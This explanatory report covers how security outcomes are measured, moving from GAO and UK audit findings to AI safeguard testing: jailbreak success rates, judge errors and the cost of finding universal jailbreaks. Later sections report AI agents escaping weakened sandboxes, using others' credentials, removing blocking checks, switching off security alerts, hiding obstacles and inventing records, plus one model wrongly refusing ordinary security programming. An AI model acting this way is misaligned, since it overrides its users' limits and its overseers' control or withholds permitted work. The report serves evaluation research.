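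The office was right about the alerts and the operations. A task force could double its operations while the number of victims rose. GAO could fairly answer that counting operations shows whether the initiative met its stated aim of faster and more frequent operations, but that aim was itself an activity. The survey comes closer to measuring an outcome, although it would collect opinions about security rather than evidence of it.

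The reply doesn't hold for the ransomware figure, because money lost to criminals is an outcome in the ordinary sense. GAO repeated this example in its response. However, the figure alone can't show how much of any change in losses came from the strategy.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an "outcome". The Stack also quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who treats the repair of security incidents as an outcome metric, since it shows what a company got for its spending. Faster repair is a result of the spending, but it helps customers only if it limits the damage.

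### Testing the reply on ransomware

The ransomware initiative is a good test of how hard the problem really is. Here is one possible metric of each kind:

| | Output metric | Outcome metric |
|---|---|---|
| **What it counts** | Operations against ransomware gangs per year | Successful ransomware attacks per 10,000 organisations per year |
| **Data needed** | Case records and an agreed definition of an operation | Reports of attacks, an estimate of how many go unreported, the number of organisations, and a comparison that shows what would have happened without the operations |
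| **Who has the data** | The agencies that run the operations | The Treasury, police, insurers and victims |
| **How it could improve while harm doesn't fall** | Agencies split one operation into three | Victims stop reporting attacks |

An agency could calculate the output metric from its own files. The outcome metric takes more work, mostly because some attacks go unreported and the agency has nothing to compare its results with.

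Unreported attacks also distort totals measured in money. Suppose victims pay ransomware gangs $1.6 billion in one year and report half of it. The next year they pay $1 billion, but the new incident-reporting rule has raised the reported share to 80%. The reported total is $800 million in both years, so the reporting rule, itself one of the strategy's initiatives, would hide another initiative's success in cutting payments by 37.5%. Regular anonymous surveys of randomly chosen organisations could estimate the reported share and correct for this, at least roughly.

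Analysts could use gangs that the police left alone as the comparison. Suppose police seize one gang's servers and its victims fall from 100 a month to 40, while the victims of all other gangs rise from 200 to 220. If ransomware was growing by 10% everywhere, the first gang would have hit 110 victims without the seizure, so the operation prevented 110 − 40 = 70 attacks a month. But if ransomware wasn't growing, and members of the first gang joined its rivals and hit the 20 extra victims there, the operation prevented only 60 − 20 = 40. An honest analyst would have to report both figures, but a range of 40 to 70 attacks a month is still far more useful than a record that one operation was completed.

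The office had a point about attribution, and crediting a fall in harm to all 69 initiatives together would be even harder, but this doesn't justify having no outcome metrics. The staff also told GAO that meaningful outcome metrics do not currently exist anywhere in cybersecurity. That goes too far, because Microsoft's researchers had by then published their estimate of how much multi-factor login reduces account takeovers.

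The office agreed to develop outcome metrics where an initiative allows them. As of August 2025, GAO listed this recommendation as open, and the office expected to meet it with a 2026 update to the plan. The recommendation on costs was also open. The office rejects it, saying that White House budget rules restrict agencies from disclosing future spending plans. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) mentions a related open request for outcome metrics on eight initiatives for sharing threat information.

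The White House's March 2026 National Cyber Strategy gives relatively few details on how agencies will implement it, according to Mondaq's *White House's New Cyber Strategy And Executive Order Seek To Deter Adversaries*. This makes it less clear which initiatives the promised metrics would cover.

### Health records for 18 million people

GAO's *Electronic Health Records*, published in June 2026, found similar gaps in a single computer system, which should be easier to evaluate than a national strategy. The audit covers the federal electronic health record, which the Defense Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), the Coast Guard and the government's ocean and weather agency share. When the VA finishes introducing it, more than 500,000 staff will use it to care for over 18 million people. The Defense Department is primarily responsible for its security, and a joint Defense Department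 and VA office directs and oversees the shared work.

GAO compared the joint office's efforts with eight practices for cooperation between agencies. The office generally followed five, such as defining roles and including everyone relevant. It partly followed the two on common goals and leadership. It did not follow the practice on accountability, because it had no performance metrics.

The office did have some goals for fiscal 2025, including holding tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary attack, and developing a joint process for reducing risks. It reported that an exercise took place and that the process had advanced. In January 2026, more than three months into fiscal 2026, it was still working on that year's goals. The two departments had requested about $46 million to fund the office for the year.

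Holding an exercise is an output and is weak evidence that the agencies could handle a real attack. The same exercise could have produced a better metric, such as how long it took all four agencies to receive a usable warning. If that took nine hours and the office set a target of two, the next exercise would show whether warnings had become faster.

The office had also planned to gather more direct evidence through a test in which hired attackers would try to cross from one department's systems into the other's. It paused the test in 2024, citing the departments' different rules on vetting staff and a lack of resources, and later suspended it permanently. Officials pointed out that each department still tests its own systems, but separate tests could easily miss a route between the two.

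Another project that nobody tracked against a fixed goal has been delayed. The office began drafting a joint plan for managing incidents in 2021. In May 2025 it expected to finish by September, and in February 2026 it expected to finish by April.

GAO examined cooperation rather than the system's defences, so it did not find that the records were insecure. The Defense Department disagreed with the report. The VA generally agreed with the findings but took no position on the two recommendations, which GAO lists as open. By May 2026 the joint office had no director or deputy director.

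Some effects of real attacks can be counted. In February 2024, ransomware hit a company that processes prescriptions, leaving the VA with a backlog of about a million prescription claims. Delayed prescriptions would be a sensible outcome metric for a health system. But attacks of that size are rare, so the office would need results from realistic tests for the years in between.

### Britain's missing baseline

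The British government had trouble establishing how secure it was. In 2019 the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, reported that the government did not know whether it would meet the goals of its 2016–2021 cybersecurity programme. The office returned to the subject in *Government cyber resilience* (2025).

Before 2023, the central Government Security Group asked departments to rate themselves against its minimum standards. It estimated from their answers that 25% of government organisations met the standards in 2022. The National Audit Office called these data "limited and subjective". In April 2023 the group began agreeing with each department what level of resilience it needed, based on its role and how likely attackers were to target it. Independent assessors now check the results under a scheme called GovAssure. According to the National Audit Office,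 the government first had detailed and reliable data in 2024.

The 25% figure is therefore a poor baseline for later progress. Suppose assessors had found in 2024 that 20% of organisations met the same standards. Security might have got worse, or organisations might have overrated their own security in 2022. The government could have found out which by having assessors recheck a random sample of the 2022 answers. If they had confirmed only 60% of the claimed passes, and found no passes among the organisations that had reported failing, the true figure for 2022 would have been about 15%, and 20% in 2024 would have been an improvement.

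GovAssure assessors had examined 58 critical systems by August 2024 and found significant gaps, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. The government chose these systems for their importance, so they don't represent all its systems. The government also did not know how vulnerable at least 228 outdated systems were. Any percentage based on assessed systems leaves those out, just as patch coverage leaves out unlisted computers.

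The auditors wanted GovAssure to focus more on improving resilience, according to Civil Service World's *Government must address cyber security staffing shortage, NAO warns*. Independent assessment makes the data more trustworthy, but a pass, like a good FISMA rating, doesn't show that fewer attacks succeed.

### Four recurring faults

A programme needs a baseline, which is a figure from before it began, collected in the same way as the later ones. The American cybersecurity strategy nearly had one in the Treasury's ransomware total for 2021, two years before the strategy came out, but GAO cited that total only to show that such data existed.

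Targets were also missing. Even with a baseline of $886 million, officials would have to decide in advance whether a fall to $800 million counted as success. Otherwise they could claim any fall as a success and blame any rise on the criminals. A target needs a measurable threshold as well as a date. Britain aimed to have its critical government functions "significantly hardened" against attack by 2025, but without a threshold, nobody can check whether it did.

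Auditors, too, sometimes count activity instead of measuring results. In November 2026, GAO reviewed 22 agencies' plans for "zero trust", in which a network checks every user and device instead of trusting those already inside. Almost all had plans, but only five had addressed all the federal guidance that GAO selected. GAO concluded that the other 17 were at greater risk. That is plausible, but GAO scored the agencies' plans. To show a difference in risk, it would have to compare break-ins at agencies with more and less complete plans but similar exposure to attack.

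Someone has to collect the figures, keep them current and use them in decisions, and these jobs often fall to different people. For ransomware, the Treasury collects the figures while the National Cyber Director's office is responsible for the strategy. Putting one agency in charge doesn't always help. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, ran a dashboard of the federal cybersecurity workforce but did not use it for its own planning, according to FedScoop's *OPM isn’t using its own dashboard for cyber workforce planning*. Five of the six other agencies that GAO examined had stopped using it too. In August 2025 the dashboard still showed data from the previous September. OPM updated the data to March after meeting with GAO's auditors.

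## Testing safeguards against misuse: success rates and cost of attack

AI developers can test safeguards by attacking their own model thousands of times with the safeguards on and off, a comparison that government auditors can rarely make for the controls they assess. But the results are easy to misread, because two testers can attack the same model on the same day and report very different numbers.

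### From a harmful request to a rate

Testers start with a set of harmful requests, such as questions about making a nerve agent. They make one or more attempts at each request, wording it as an attacker might. The model answers or refuses, and any filters around it may block the exchange. A judge, usually another model but sometimes a person, then decides whether each response counts as a failure of the safeguards. The attack success rate is the number of failures divided by the total.

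Researchers calculate success rates per attempt or per request, and publish both kinds of figure under the same name. Suppose testers make 5 attempts at each of 100 requests, and the judge marks 60 of the 500 responses as harmful. If those 60 responses come from 35 different requests, the success rate is 12% per attempt (60 ÷ 500) but 35% per request (35 ÷ 100).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the attack success rate as an estimate, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial is an estimate of how other patients would do. The value being estimated depends on a threat model, the kinds of request that matter, and a rule for what counts as success. The testers' own set of requests stands in for the kinds that matter, and their judge stands in for the rule. Either can be a poor substitute. Two rates are comparable only if both accurately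 estimate the same thing. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, found that well-known studies often fail to meet one of these conditions.

### How many tries?

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. If each try has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

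If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. A model that almost always resists a first try will therefore almost certainly fail against an attacker who makes hundreds of tries.

A published comparison of two attack methods reported that the researchers' own method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had drawn 392 responses to each request and counted as successful if the most promising one was harmful, while the older method had drawn only one response. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The new method may still be better, but these figures can't show that it is.

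They also tested how often repeating a request would work without any other attack method. They took 160 plain requests from another study and gave each one 50 times to Llama 2 7B, an older open-weight model. With the model set to vary its answers widely, at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The other study had reported 31% for a single plain try and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, each with about 50 tries. Most of the 17 methods did worse than repeating the plain request, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges.

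The average success rate per attempt is not enough to work out the risk from a persistent attacker. Attacks on two models could each succeed 20% of the time, on average, across the same 100 requests. The first model always answers the same 20 requests and never answers the rest, while the second has a 20% chance of answering any request each time it is tried. Someone who tries every request 50 times will get 20 answers from the first model and almost certainly all 100 from the second.

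The right number of tries to test depends on the attacker's situation. A developer who closes an account after a few flagged requests can reasonably focus on the first few tries, if attackers can't easily open new accounts. Nobody can cut off a user who runs an open-weight model at home, so the success rate for a single try means very little in that case.

### Which requests, and what counts as an answer?

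Some test sets label harmless requests as harmful. In the set of 160, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Answering harmless requests worsens a model's score, even though the model should answer them.

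The wording of a request can matter as much as its subject. Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark put 627 terrorism-related requests to each model and varied what users said about themselves. According to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), users who said they were terrorists planning an atrocity got a usable response just under 2% of the time, while those who said they were safety researchers got one 16.9% of the time. A test set containing only requests with an openly violent purpose would have missed most of the problem.

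In the same benchmark, the failure rate depends heavily on which answers count as failures. Of the 134 models tested, 81 gave complete answers and another 51 gave useful advice. The failure rate is 60% if only complete answers count and 99% if useful advice counts too.

Testers can reduce the problem of wording by choosing requests that are harmful whatever the user's stated purpose. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 technical requests of this kind for FAR.AI, an AI security research nonprofit. Two outside experts rated whether each request was scientifically reasonable, whether it was harmful beyond ordinary research, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing its content. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where legitimate industry uses some of the same procedures.

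### Errors by the judge

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its recall is the share of truly harmful responses that it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. If *a* is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that testers should expect to measure, for one try per request, as

expected measured rate = recall × *a* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *a*)

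In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's responses. The measured rates nevertheless come out at 0.60 and 0.46. This happens if the judge has 90% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate on the first system's responses, but 76% and 16% on the second's:

- first system: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60
- second system: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

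The two systems' results differ only because the judge made different mistakes about each, but a reader would conclude that the second system was safer. The judge's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so reporting it wouldn't reveal the problem.

An earlier study found that two judges often marked Claude 2.1's particular style of safe response as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning that judge models may favour longer responses and models from their own developer.

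Missed successes and false alarms affect an estimate of effectiveness differently. If a filter cuts the true success rate from 20% to 4%, its effectiveness is 80%. A judge with 76.4% recall and no false alarms would measure rates of 15.3% and 3.1%, which still give an effectiveness of 80% because the judge misses the same share of successes with and without the filter. If the judge also had a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, the measured rates would be 17.1% and 5.3%, and the effectiveness would appear to be 69%. False alarms matter more as a safeguard improves, and for a perfect safeguard they would make up the whole measured rate.

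Testers who know the judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

*a* = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the unfiltered model, (0.171 − 0.023) ÷ (0.764 − 0.023) recovers the 20%. The correction is only as accurate as the error rates, which testers must estimate separately for each model and each kind of attack. Chouldechova and colleagues say that studies rarely estimate them even for each model.

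FAR.AI did check its judge by model and by subject. Its staff labelled 600 responses by hand, then reviewed the 84 cases where their labels differed from the automated judge's. The judge had the recall of 76.4% and false-alarm rate of 2.3% used above. Its recall ranged from 67% for biology to 89% for hacking, so it missed a third of the harmful biology responses, which affects how to read FAR.AI's results.

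### Compliance that doesn't help

A model can appear to comply with a harmful request without giving a criminal anything useful. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran 225 automated attacks on each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. A judge from the other model's developer assessed each model's responses. One of the researchers then read every response that the judges had counted as a success and kept only those with specific, usable steps towards causing harm.

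| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate according to the judge | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| Success rate after the check by hand | 45.8% | 0% |

The judge had often given Claude's responses credit for their format even when they were refusals. By the judge's count, GPT-4o was about one and a half times as easy to attack as Claude. The check showed that only GPT-4o had given any real help.

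The hand check also has weaknesses, because one person read each response once and kept no record of the individual decisions. Riegler and colleagues therefore ran three automated graders with a stricter published scoring guide, and all three ranked the models the same way. The two graders that scored every response put GPT-4o at 42.7% and 44.0%, and Claude at 11.6% and 4.9%. The third grader's content filter stopped it from scoring 51 responses.

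Even specific steps may be wrong. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can reduce a model's accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 92%. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it. Their own test didn't check whether the harmful responses were correct. To find out whether a response would help someone, testers need to compare people who have the model with people who don't.

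### How long does it take to break in?

Someone planning a biological attack has dozens of questions, so a lucky answer to one helps little. A universal jailbreak, which works for most requests in a domain, helps far more. Some testers therefore measure the hours or money it takes to find one. This measure has an advantage over the success rate, because a model that resists 99.9% of attempts can still be vulnerable to a single jailbreak that anyone can reuse.

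The AI Security Institute measures the effort needed to get past safeguards in expert time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in that time between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, the head of the institute's attack team, said the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours. The most recent public figure is similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

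The drop from seven hours to six doesn't mean that safeguards got worse, because a single time depends a lot on luck. If a team needs seven hours on average and has the same chance of success at every moment, it will still finish within the first hour about 13% of the time. Luck is less likely to explain a 40-fold difference. Attackers also learn new methods and write better software between tests. If they have improved, a steady time of six or seven hours means that the safeguards have improved as well.

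These times are for skilled staff who can use a custom program to send a model thousands of prompts. An amateur might take weeks or give up. The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, so its figures measure only how long safeguards delay an expert. Davies found only a weak link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (an R² of 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation). He attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards, so developers can't expect their models to become harder to attack just by becoming more capable.

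### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. In July 2026 it published a leaderboard that compares the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had put together by hand.

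Running every combination on all 360 harmful requests would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. The requests were split evenly across five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. The researchers first tried each combination on 8 requests per domain. In any domain where at least half succeeded, they tried it on 24 requests, again requiring at least half to succeed. They tried the combinations that passed on all 72 requests for the domain, and called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

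| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,200 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,200 if one exists |

The expert's skill made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of random combinations worked on Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the rates were about 2% and 46%. The dollar figures assume random search, so they would be too high for an attacker with similar experience and the same tools, and too low for someone who had to build the tools first. FAR.AI regards them as a way to rank models rather than as real prices.

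The price also depends heavily on how the testers calculate it. The $58 is FAR.AI's total spending on random attacks against Grok divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an average of $24 for hacking alone. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure it works. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate that adds the cost of confirming a jailbreak on about 100 requests and discounts near-copies of the same idea. By this estimate, a hacking jailbreak for Grok costs $206, more than eight times the $24 average, and chemistry becomes Grok's cheapest domain at $102.

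FAR.AI claims a more than hundredfold gap between models by comparing the simple average for Grok with a second-method figure for the strongest models. When the second method is used for every model, the gap is at least 69-fold to 139-fold for Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24-fold to 46-fold for Gemini. These figures exclude biology, where random search found nothing on any of the four models. The ranking stayed the same under all the assumptions the researchers tried.

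### What "none found" means

FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 for finding a universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT is a lower limit inferred from a search that found none, rather than an amount it spent. If a share *p* of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of testing 1,000 random ones and finding none would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A tester who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 combinations work. At that rate, an attacker would have to test about 333 combinations on average to find one. If a thorough test of each cost $40, the search would cost about $13,300.

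The limit depends on the tester's budget as well as on the model. If FAR.AI had tested 10,000 combinations without success, the same formula would have given a limit about ten times as high, although the model would have been no safer. The limit also applies only to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first day, and $14,200 is not much money for an organised criminal group.

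More importantly, the limit applies only to random search among these combinations. FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues describe these attacks as particularly effective against the most robust models but much more expensive to run. FAR.AI also tested the models only in conversation, not as agents with tools. A model could pass this test even if the AI Security Institute's experts could break its safeguards within hours.

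The judge recognised only 76.4% of successful responses and wrongly counted 2.3% of unsuccessful ones as successes. A jailbreak must therefore actually succeed on about 98% of requests before its expected measured rate reaches the 75% pass mark, because (0.75 − 0.023) ÷ (0.764 − 0.023) = 0.98. In biology, the judge recognised 67% of successes and had no false alarms in the sample, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would have an average measured rate of 67% and usually miss the pass mark. Some jailbreaks must produce responses that the judge recognises more easily, since the expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weak evidence that those models are safe in that domain.

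Errors by the judge probably don't explain the results for Claude and GPT. For each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, FAR.AI's staff read 100 randomly chosen responses to attacks and found no successful jailbreaks that the judge had missed. FAR.AI also ran the first stage on the newer Claude and GPT models at a lower reasoning setting than it used for Grok and Gemini, which should have made the Claude and GPT models easier to break.

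### A minimum standard, and a scale for severity

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. It requires that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed attack techniques can reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. The defences a developer would need to meet it are all publicly described and already in use at other companies. FAR.AI says a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it certainly lacks up-to-date protection. This fits Herley's point that no test can prove a system secure.

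Rohin Shah, who directs safety research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results do not comprehensively assess Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. The objection is partly fair, since the count of 231 treats all jailbreaks alike. But each one had to succeed on three-quarters of the requests in a domain such as explosives or chemical weapons, so few of them can be trivial.

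A dispute in June 2026 showed why a jailbreak's severity matters. The US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak that got a model to find software flaws. The company replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. There was no agreed way to judge how much the jailbreak added. The government lifted the suspension about three weeks later, after government researchers tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong".

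Anthropic then drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from 0 to 4. Scores depend on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it applies, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak scores 0 if a publicly available tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time. The scale therefore accounts for displacement (attackers switching to other tools), which a success rate does not measure.

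None of these metrics measures how easily jailbreaks spread. If one person spends $14,000 finding a jailbreak and posts it online, a thousand others can use it for free until the developer notices and blocks it. A developer that fixes jailbreaks within an hour could be safer than one whose model costs twice as much to break but stays broken for a month, so evaluations should report the time to a fix alongside the cost of an attack.

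### One question at a time

Most of these tests score a model's response to a single prompt, and many count a refusal as the right response. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) criticises both practices. Anthropic thinks a safety test should show whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be.

Testing a model with a single prompt misses harm that develops over a conversation. Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a user who says he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a partner with secure finances. Each question sounds kind, but together they amount to planning a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user, so the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

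The network equipment company Cisco tested the same group of models with single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-prompt attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

Some of this increase comes from having more tries. If a model has an independent 3% chance of a bad response at each turn, it will fail 14% of five-turn conversations and 46% of twenty-turn ones under Anthropic's rule. A failure rate for conversations therefore can't be interpreted without their length. But Cisco also found that models ranked differently in conversations than on single prompts, which repetition alone can't explain. If each model had one fixed chance of failure per turn, longer conversations would raise every rate but leave the ranking unchanged. A buyer who chose the model with the lowest failure rate on single prompts might not get the one with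 the lowest rate in conversations.

Refusal tests can count bad responses as successes and safe ones as failures. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well, but a person in crisis needs sympathy and directions to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's paper: "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests while withholding operational details that would enable harm. A judge who only looks for refusals would mark such a response as a failure even if it contained nothing dangerous.

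Anthropic also recommends deciding whether a test is meant to describe a model's behaviour or to show that a particular change caused it. Only the second kind measures effectiveness, and it needs a comparison. The *Jailbreak v0.5 whitepaper* from MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks, makes one kind of comparison. Its "Resilience Gap" is the difference between a system's safety score on ordinary harmful prompts and its score under known jailbreaks. A small gap can be misleading, because a system that falls from 99% to 90% is much safer than one that falls from 60% to 58%, even though its gap is larger.

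To isolate the safeguards' effect, testers have to switch them off for part of the test. This can be dangerous, since it can let a model probe beyond the test environment. Some of Anthropic's tests ran without the usual safeguards. After incidents of its own, the company temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access and began monitoring others in real time.

### What robustness costs

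Refusing more requests improves any robustness score, so an attack success rate or a jailbreak price is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model refuses harmless requests and how much the safeguards add to the cost of running it.

In *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines the first two figures in a single index. The index is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of related harmless requests that it answers, with more weight on refusals. The harmful requests concern things that almost everyone condemns. The index leaves out subjects such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement, so a high score shows only how a model handles the clearest cases.

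The weighting can decide which model scores higher. Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones, while another refuses 88% and answers 95%. If refusals count twice as much as answers, the second model wins by 90.3 to 85.3. If they count nine times as much, the first wins by 94.2 to 88.7. The first weighting might suit a school's homework helper, and the second might suit a model that could help design a pathogen. Readers can apply their own weights only if the testers publish both rates.

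Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services but runs open-weight models without added filters. This is a sensible threat model for deliberate misuse, since an attacker could also run an open-weight model without filters. It would be the wrong threat model for a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter.

Mistaken refusals also affect ordinary work. When the developers of Ruby on Rails (2026), a popular framework for building websites, compared AI models on programming tasks, Claude Fable 5 seemed to mistake an ordinary security task for misuse. Its successor, Fable 5.1, seemed less likely to do this. Fable 5 was one of the two models that FAR.AI failed to break, so whatever made it robust may also have hindered legitimate programming. A few programming tasks aren't enough to show by how much.

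Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations for help with dangerous weapons, show that developers can reduce the extra refusals and computation that safeguards cause. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported that an early version increased refusals in real use by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported that a newer system refused 0.05% of real traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a simpler classifier that read every exchange in full. Most of the saving comes from giving every conversation a first check that takes little computing power and sending only suspicious ones to a more demanding classifier.

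A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 blocked requests in every million. Some of the 500 will be real attempts at misuse, so the share of wrongly refused requests is lower than 0.05%. But most of the wrongly refused requests probably come from people whose work resembles misuse. If one request in a thousand came from biologists and 400 of the 500 blocked requests were theirs, the filter would refuse 40% of their requests but very few of anyone else's. A developer can check for this by measuring the refusal rate separately for the users most likely to be affected.

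## Measuring how often a model misbehaves on its own

An agent can do harm even while working for an honest user, for example by deleting a colleague's files to free up disk space. The misbehaviour rate is the share of test runs in which a model acts against instructions or rules when nobody is attacking it. Measuring it doesn't require someone to play the attacker, as a jailbreak test does. The misbehaviour rate is the natural metric for safety measures meant to improve a model's own conduct, such as training it to stay within its permissions.

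Choosing the runs is difficult. A model doing ordinary work has little reason to break rules, so testers who set ordinary tasks may see no failures for weeks. Testers who build tempting situations see more failures, but they don't learn how often such situations come up in real use. If a model misbehaves in 3% of tempting situations, the same test result is consistent with very different numbers of failures in real use. The model would misbehave about 3 times in a million real tasks if one task in 10,000 is tempting, and about 300 times if one in 100 is.

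### Fixed tests, real use and automated auditors

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways in which the company checks whether its models behave as intended. The first is the fixed test. When staff find a kind of failure, they build a set of tasks that tend to provoke it, write criteria for judging the results, and run the same set on each new model. The tests for the GPT-6.2 models cover, among other things:

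- getting round an explicit refusal of permission
- hiding from the user an obstacle that stopped the model from finishing
- destroying data or exposing sensitive information
- carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents

Fixed tests are the best of the three methods for comparing models because the tasks stay the same. However, these tests are poor at finding failures nobody has thought of yet. They also become less reliable over time, because newer models may detect that a setting is artificial when older models did not.

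OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but the earlier GPT-5 Thinking had scored 89%, so there was no gain among the "Thinking" models. The Model Spec also covers tone and personality, so GPT-5.4 Thinking's 13% non-compliance is not a rate of dangerous acts.

The second method is to observe models in training and in real use. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour during training, and staff can change or pause the training if the flags increase. It also monitors agents working inside the company, and found one that had switched off security alerts after misreading an instruction about Slack messages. The model's behaviour in real use is what matters, and real use produces situations that no test designer would have invented.

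Misbehaviour rates from real use are hard to compare. If a model's flags fall from 20 to 10 per 100,000 tasks after an update, the update may have helped, or staff may have started giving the model easier work. Monitors also miss some misbehaviour, and when a safeguard blocks an action, nobody finds out what the model would have done next. OpenAI's researchers use agents differently from a hospital's billing department, so a rate measured in one setting may not apply in the other.

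Replaying old conversations removes part of this problem. OpenAI takes real conversations, strips out details that identify the user, and has different models continue each one from the same point. For agents, a separate language model imitates the tools' responses, using a snapshot of the code and a record of the original session. Every model then faces the same realistic work. The imitation is imperfect, though, and a tool response that contradicts an earlier one can reveal that the session is simulated.

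OpenAI's third method uses AI agents to search for failures. An auditor agent changes a task or its surroundings, observes how the model responds, and uses the results to plan its next attempt. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Only this method of the three can find a rare and serious failure before it happens to a customer.

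An audit can't show how common a failure is. An auditor that finds one failure in 5,000 attempts has not measured a failure rate of 0.02%, because it chose each attempt to make failure more likely. It would probably find more failures in the same model with twice the computing power, so a count of audit findings depends on the effort of the search as much as on the model's behavior. Instead of counting findings, OpenAI checks them and turns them into fixed tests, which can measure a rate.

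### Current rates and what they count

Anthropic tested its recent models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without escaping it, so the right response was usually to give up. Testers counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rate was 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

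These rates measure how often a model breaks the rules after it has failed to complete a task honestly and has an opportunity to cheat. They are useful for comparing models under that pressure. The 39% figure greatly overstates how often Mythos 5 breaks its rules in everyday use, because few everyday tasks are impossible and few sandboxes are weakened on purpose.

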